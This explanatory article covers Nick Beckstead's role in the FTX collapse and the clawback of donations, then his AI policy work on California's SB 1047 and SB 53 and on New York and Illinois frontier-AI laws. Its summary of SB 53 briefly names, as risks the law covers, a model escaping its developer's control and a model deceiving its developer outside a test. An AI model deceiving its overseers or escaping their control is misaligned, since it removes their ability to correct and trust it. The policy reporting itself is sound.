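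Another former employee, who quit in early 2018 and blamed Bankman-Fried for much of what went wrong, published a reply to TIME. He thought Bankman-Fried had been a bad chief executive, but his own dealings with him had been better than the article suggested. Bankman-Fried had let him tell applicants why they should not join. Alameda had also paid him for a stake they had discussed but never put in writing, which he considered fair. He was at least 80% confident that the ownership dispute was more complicated than TIME implied. But he agreed that Alameda's accounts had been bad, and thought he could have done better at predicting that FTX's would be too.

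These accounts make Beckstead's decision easier to understand, but they don't fully refute the complaints. Alameda's success was good evidence against the prediction that it would fail, but hardly any evidence against the charge that Bankman-Fried lied to investors and broke his word to his partners. One of MacAskill's readers also pointed out that people who stayed on good terms with FTX kept access to its money, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they trusted Bankman-Fried.

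Some people still had doubts. A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure wrote below the resignation statement that almost every leader of the movement he spoke to had told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied more than most people. Lightcone had accepted the Future Fund's money anyway, partly because this left other funders with more to spend elsewhere. Another commenter had asked leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and heard only that the early split at Alameda had been hard and that those who left felt cheated. Someone else who replied to MacAskill had put the risk of FTX losing customers' funds at 10% a year in November 2021, the month Beckstead started. He lowered his estimate to 5% the following March, and was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud.

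Beckstead is most open to criticism over checks on FTX, because that criticism does not depend on who told him what in 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism had already had trouble with a cryptocurrency donor, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX. After American prosecutors charged him, the Centre promised a new policy on vetting donors and hired a firm to research those who gave more than $20,000 a year, Semafor reported. MacAskill now thinks that learning how badly FTX was governed would have helped much more than pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried. FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and a prospective head of its foundation could have asked about all three.

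He could also have asked where the money came from. FTX had publicly promised the foundation at least 1% of its revenue from fees. But *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), written for the bankruptcy court, cited a finding by FTX's new management that the grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's. Bankman-Fried might well have lied to him about this, as he did to others.

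In Beckstead's defence, professional investors with more expertise had also missed the fraud. A commenter on the critic's post doubted that any effective altruist group outside FTX had done even $60,000 worth of investigation, and thought no group saw this as its job. He added that investigating somebody so powerful would have been very hard and would have required financial independence. Still, $60,000 is 0.06% of the $100 million the Future Fund planned to give away in its first year. An investigation of that size might not have uncovered the fraud, but it could have given Beckstead grounds to refuse the job or insist on conditions, much as Our World in Data's trustees had refused their grant. About 20 months after the bankruptcy, *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* still listed as an open question what checks Beckstead had made.

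According to a New Yorker report that the critic also cited, someone warned a private Slack group of the movement's leaders in July 2022 that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The public accounts do not show whether Beckstead belonged to the group or saw the message.

### Leaving the boards

After the collapse, the other trustees of Effective Ventures excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about the FTX bankruptcy. The exclusion spread well beyond FTX because the collapse affected so many of the charities' other decisions. Beckstead left the British and American boards on 23 August 2023. He said he had been unable to take part in a large part of their work when they especially needed engaged members, and that this might not change for a while. His statement did not discuss the 2018 warnings. Former colleagues praised his judgment and kindness, and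 one commenter reasonably asked why a trustee who could contribute so little had stayed for nine months.

The Charity Commission, the British regulator, had opened its own inquiry in December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) does not name the two trustees with links to FTX but identifies one as the chief executive of the FTX Foundation. It was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the foundation. Until October 2022, the charity did not require trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest when they joined. The Commission criticised this as a risk, but found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX's money or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests.

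### How FTX reclaimed its donations

When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its remaining property forms an estate, which managers run for the benefit of its creditors. The managers can ask the court to undo payments the company made before it failed if it meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than fair value in return, as donors usually do. A charity may therefore have to return a gift even if it accepted it in good faith. Federal law covers payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws often cover four. The Future Fund opened less than nine months before FTX filed, so all its grants fell within the shorter period.

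FTX's lawyers contacted more than 300 non-profits, which together had received over $200 million from FTX and its related companies. According to Cleary, by March 2024 the lawyers had collected about $70 million from more than 50 of them without going to court. They started with the largest gifts and decided that the smallest would cost more to pursue than they were worth. But in *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly wrote about the work of Open Philanthropy's legal team and knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters demanding the money.

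Effective Ventures returned $26,786,503, everything its two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this and the American one about $22.54 million. In return, the FTX estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter who discussed the court papers with Habryka thought the charity had stronger defences for the 2018 gifts, because they were more than four years old and Alameda may still have been solvent when it made them. Effective Ventures said it paid the settlement only with money that had come from FTX or that other donors had knowingly given for that purpose.

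Groups working on AI safety faced the same demands. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on existential risk, returned all the money it had received from FTX. FTX had also transferred at least $6.5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit where Beckstead later worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). In October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain details of the payments and any contracts.

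Many grantees therefore could not count on money the Future Fund had promised or safely spend what it had already paid them. MacAskill wrote that this threw the plans of dozens of projects into disarray. Many of the fund's AI safety grantees were individuals or small projects, which have little to fall back on when a grant disappears.

The $70 million recovered from non-profits was less than 1% of the missing customer money. FTX's customers did much better than anyone had expected when it failed in November 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024) reported that the court had approved a plan to repay them in full, though it valued their cryptocurrency at that month's low prices.

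In July 2023 the estate also sued Beckstead, along with Bankman-Fried, the FTX Foundation, a former foundation employee called Ross Rheingans-Yoo and several companies. CoinDesk's *FTX Seeks to Recover $71M From Its Philanthropic and Life Science Arms* (2023) reported that the case concerned roughly $71.5 million in donations to and investments in life sciences firms. Much of the money had gone through Latona, a Bahamian organisation that the estate called a sham non-profit. In an amended complaint, the estate alleged that Beckstead, Bankman-Fried and Rheingans-Yoo wanted to profit from the investments and had deliberately obscured Latona's role. According to a forum commenter who summarised the original complaint, the only count against Beckstead concerned a $3.25 million gift to one company, and the estate did not allege that he knew of the fraud. The estate's lawyers interviewed him in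 February 2024. By May the estate had settled the whole case except for the claims against Bankman-Fried, so no court ruled on the allegations against Beckstead.

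## What has Beckstead done in AI policy since?

After FTX collapsed, Beckstead turned from funding work on AI to advising on policy, and then to campaigning for laws. By the end of June 2023, the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead* page described him as a consultant on AI governance and safety. He also worked as Policy Lead at the Center for AI Safety, one of the non-profits that had received money from FTX. On his personal page, *About Me*, last updated on 18 February 2025, he wrote that he had "recently founded" the Secure AI Project and listed the other two roles, without dates, as earlier work. Some wiki pages date the organisation to 2022 or 2023, but his account suggests late 2024 or early 2025.

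### SB 1047 and its veto

In California, an outside organisation called a sponsor may promote a legislator's bill and help shape it. The Center for AI Safety was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the others were Encode Justice (a youth-led group now called Encode) and Economic Security Project Action.

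The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, hire an outside auditor, and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

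Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest models, when smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on better evidence, and commissioned a working group of experts to recommend some.

Beckstead's biography does not mention SB 1047. It also gives no dates for his job at the Center, so his title alone does not show that he worked on the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center's advocacy affiliate argued for the bill in public, and 80,000 Hours interviewed him that August. Calvin later became Encode's general counsel.

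### The Secure AI Project

When Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, Beckstead's new organisation, the Secure AI Project, took the Center's place in the coalition. The bill's other sponsors were Encode and Economic Security California Action.

The Secure AI Project works at the state and federal levels. It wants the law to require safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and give companies incentives to reduce risk. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Beckstead's co-founder Thomas Woodside, who has a background in machine learning, is a senior policy adviser.

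Beckstead's colleagues have done most of the speaking in public. Woodside has spoken on California's bill, the policy director Scott Wisor on Illinois's and the analyst Andrew Doris on Utah's. Encode and Economic Security California Action gave the testimony at the final committee hearing on SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Doug Subers spoke one sentence on behalf of the Secure AI Project. These statements make the organisation's positions clear but don't show how much of any bill was Beckstead's own work.

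### What SB 53 requires

The state senate had already passed a smaller version of SB 53, by 37–0, when Wiener added its main transparency requirements in July 2025, following the working group's report. In a statement published by Encode AI (2025), Woodside said the bill would provide "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis written for the September hearing, gives the fullest description of the law. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

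The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
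- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) from theft. The company must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

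Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, before releasing it. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. But every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days, and must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them monthly on their complaints.

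Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework, and California can penalise it for breaking its own rules. The state does not prescribe how safe a model has to be. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that many leading developers already followed such practices voluntarily. It argued that competition might tempt them to cut back, and that a law binding them all would remove the temptation. This is a good reason to make voluntary promises compulsory, but SB 53 changed little for companies that were already keeping theirs. A company can still write a less demanding framework, as long as it does so openly.

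### What the September amendments removed

Wiener accepted extensive changes in early September 2025 after negotiating with the governor's office and the industry.

| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
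| Updating the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |

The lower penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first offence involving a model with $100 million in computing costs could have brought a penalty of up to $10 million. The loss of the audits may matter more, because the state now depends largely on developers and their employees to reveal when a company breaks its own framework.

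Wiener also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, which is too late for an early warning. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The *AI Safety Newsletter*, published by Beckstead's former employer, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credited Beckstead's organisation with helping to lead the campaign, though it gave the organisation's name as the "Safe AI Project".

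The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted changes. They thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and asked for 60 days for companies to correct violations. They also argued that the law should depend on how risky a model is rather than how rich its developer is. This was close to Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. They could also quote his working group, which had warned against thresholds based on a company's characteristics and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of influential models.

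Wiener replied at the hearing that start-ups cannot bear the same burdens as Google or Meta, and that the amended bill still gave them some duties. That is a reasonable answer about compliance costs, but it does not make a small company's model less dangerous. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The computing threshold has a similar weakness, since more efficient training may let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

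There is not yet much official evidence about how the law works in practice. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of reported incidents until 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. That version set penalties for developers of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York then rewrote the act to match California's more closely and dropped a requirement for outside audits. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of the audit requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days.

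Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which its legislature passed on 27 May 2026, by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Large developers must pay an independent auditor to check every year that they are following their own frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting channels for whistleblowers as another difference from the earlier laws.

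| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million per violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

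The Secure AI Project supported SB 315, and Wisor argued for the bill's audits in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. He said that "AI companies grade their own homework," but that Illinois would have someone independent check it. Capitol News Illinois described the bill as the product of negotiations among key stakeholders. Anthropic had also backed a stricter House bill that would have required child protection plans for chatbots.

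OpenAI took longer to support SB 315. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability even if their models helped to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic opposed that bill. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later told WIRED that the company's blanket support for it had been an oversight and that OpenAI had never supported the liability shield. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315.

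### Who will do the audits?

The main objection to Illinois's audits was that nobody was ready to carry them out. Trade groups pointed out that there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told WIRED that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" under a regime that was "all liability and no standards".

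Wisor expected that developers could use the four biggest accounting firms, or perhaps smaller research organisations that specialise in evaluating AI, such as METR and Transluce. The delay until 2028 should also help. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that it gave the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House has since told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so they may need auditors sooner.

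The Illinois audit is also narrower than the word "audit" may suggest, because it covers only compliance. Checking that a company ran the tests it promised to run is familiar work for an accounting firm, while judging whether those were the right tests requires much rarer knowledge. The narrow scope makes the shortage of auditors less serious, but it also allows a company to pass with a poor framework.

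### Campaigning in Republican states

California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors. In early 2026, Encode and the Secure AI Project also promoted bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, which Republicans control.

Utah's bill, HB 286, would have required the largest AI companies to publish and follow plans for both public safety and child protection. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* quoted Doris as hoping the state would show that accountability for AI harms was a bipartisan concern. It also reported a survey in which 90% of Utah voters supported requiring developers to have safety protocols. The survey question mentioned protecting children, which few people oppose, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would weigh the bill's costs.

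The White House called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda", according to the law firm Mintz (2026). This was a surprise, because the president had hinted in an order the previous December that the administration would leave state child safety laws alone. The Utah legislature let the bill die in March.

The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) examined the campaign using lobbying records. In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same law firm within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March. Shortly after they registered their lobbyists, a Republican introduced a bill they supported. The newspaper found similar timing in Utah and Tennessee. Encode also gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced the Utah bill.

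The newspaper presented Beckstead's seven years at Open Philanthropy as a link to the left because the organization's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, is a major Democratic donor. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project replied that it supports legislators of both parties and that much of the interest comes from the legislators themselves. The dates are good evidence that the two groups coordinated, but they do not show who first proposed the bills. Beckstead's old job is weak evidence about who funds his current one. The Secure AI Project could settle that question by publicly naming its donors, but it does not.

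### A patchwork, or a national standard?

Technology companies and the Trump administration have long complained that different rules in every state slow American developers down. Anthropic also wrote, when supporting SB 53, that frontier AI safety would ideally be a federal matter. Wiener agreed, but told the committee that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law.

The three state laws are more alike than the word "patchwork" implies. They share most of their definitions and thresholds and apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company is based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models have crossed the computing threshold so far, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A company can meet most of its obligations in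 all three states with the same framework, and in practice the strictest state sets the standard for the rest. Lehane told WIRED that OpenAI's policy work now centres on getting states to pass similar laws. The complaint about a patchwork would be much stronger if later states chose different definitions or required different audit methods.

Congress could still override the states. In mid-2025 the Senate dropped a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, after a campaign in which Encode organised five open letters. More recently, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting, according to a Politico report summarised in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Such rules are central to SB 53, the California law that Beckstead's organisation and Anthropic both supported. In exchange, the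 draft would let the federal government ask a judge to stop the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, a power that SB 53 does not provide.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three other frontier AI bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They are closer in ambition to the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 than to the one he signed.
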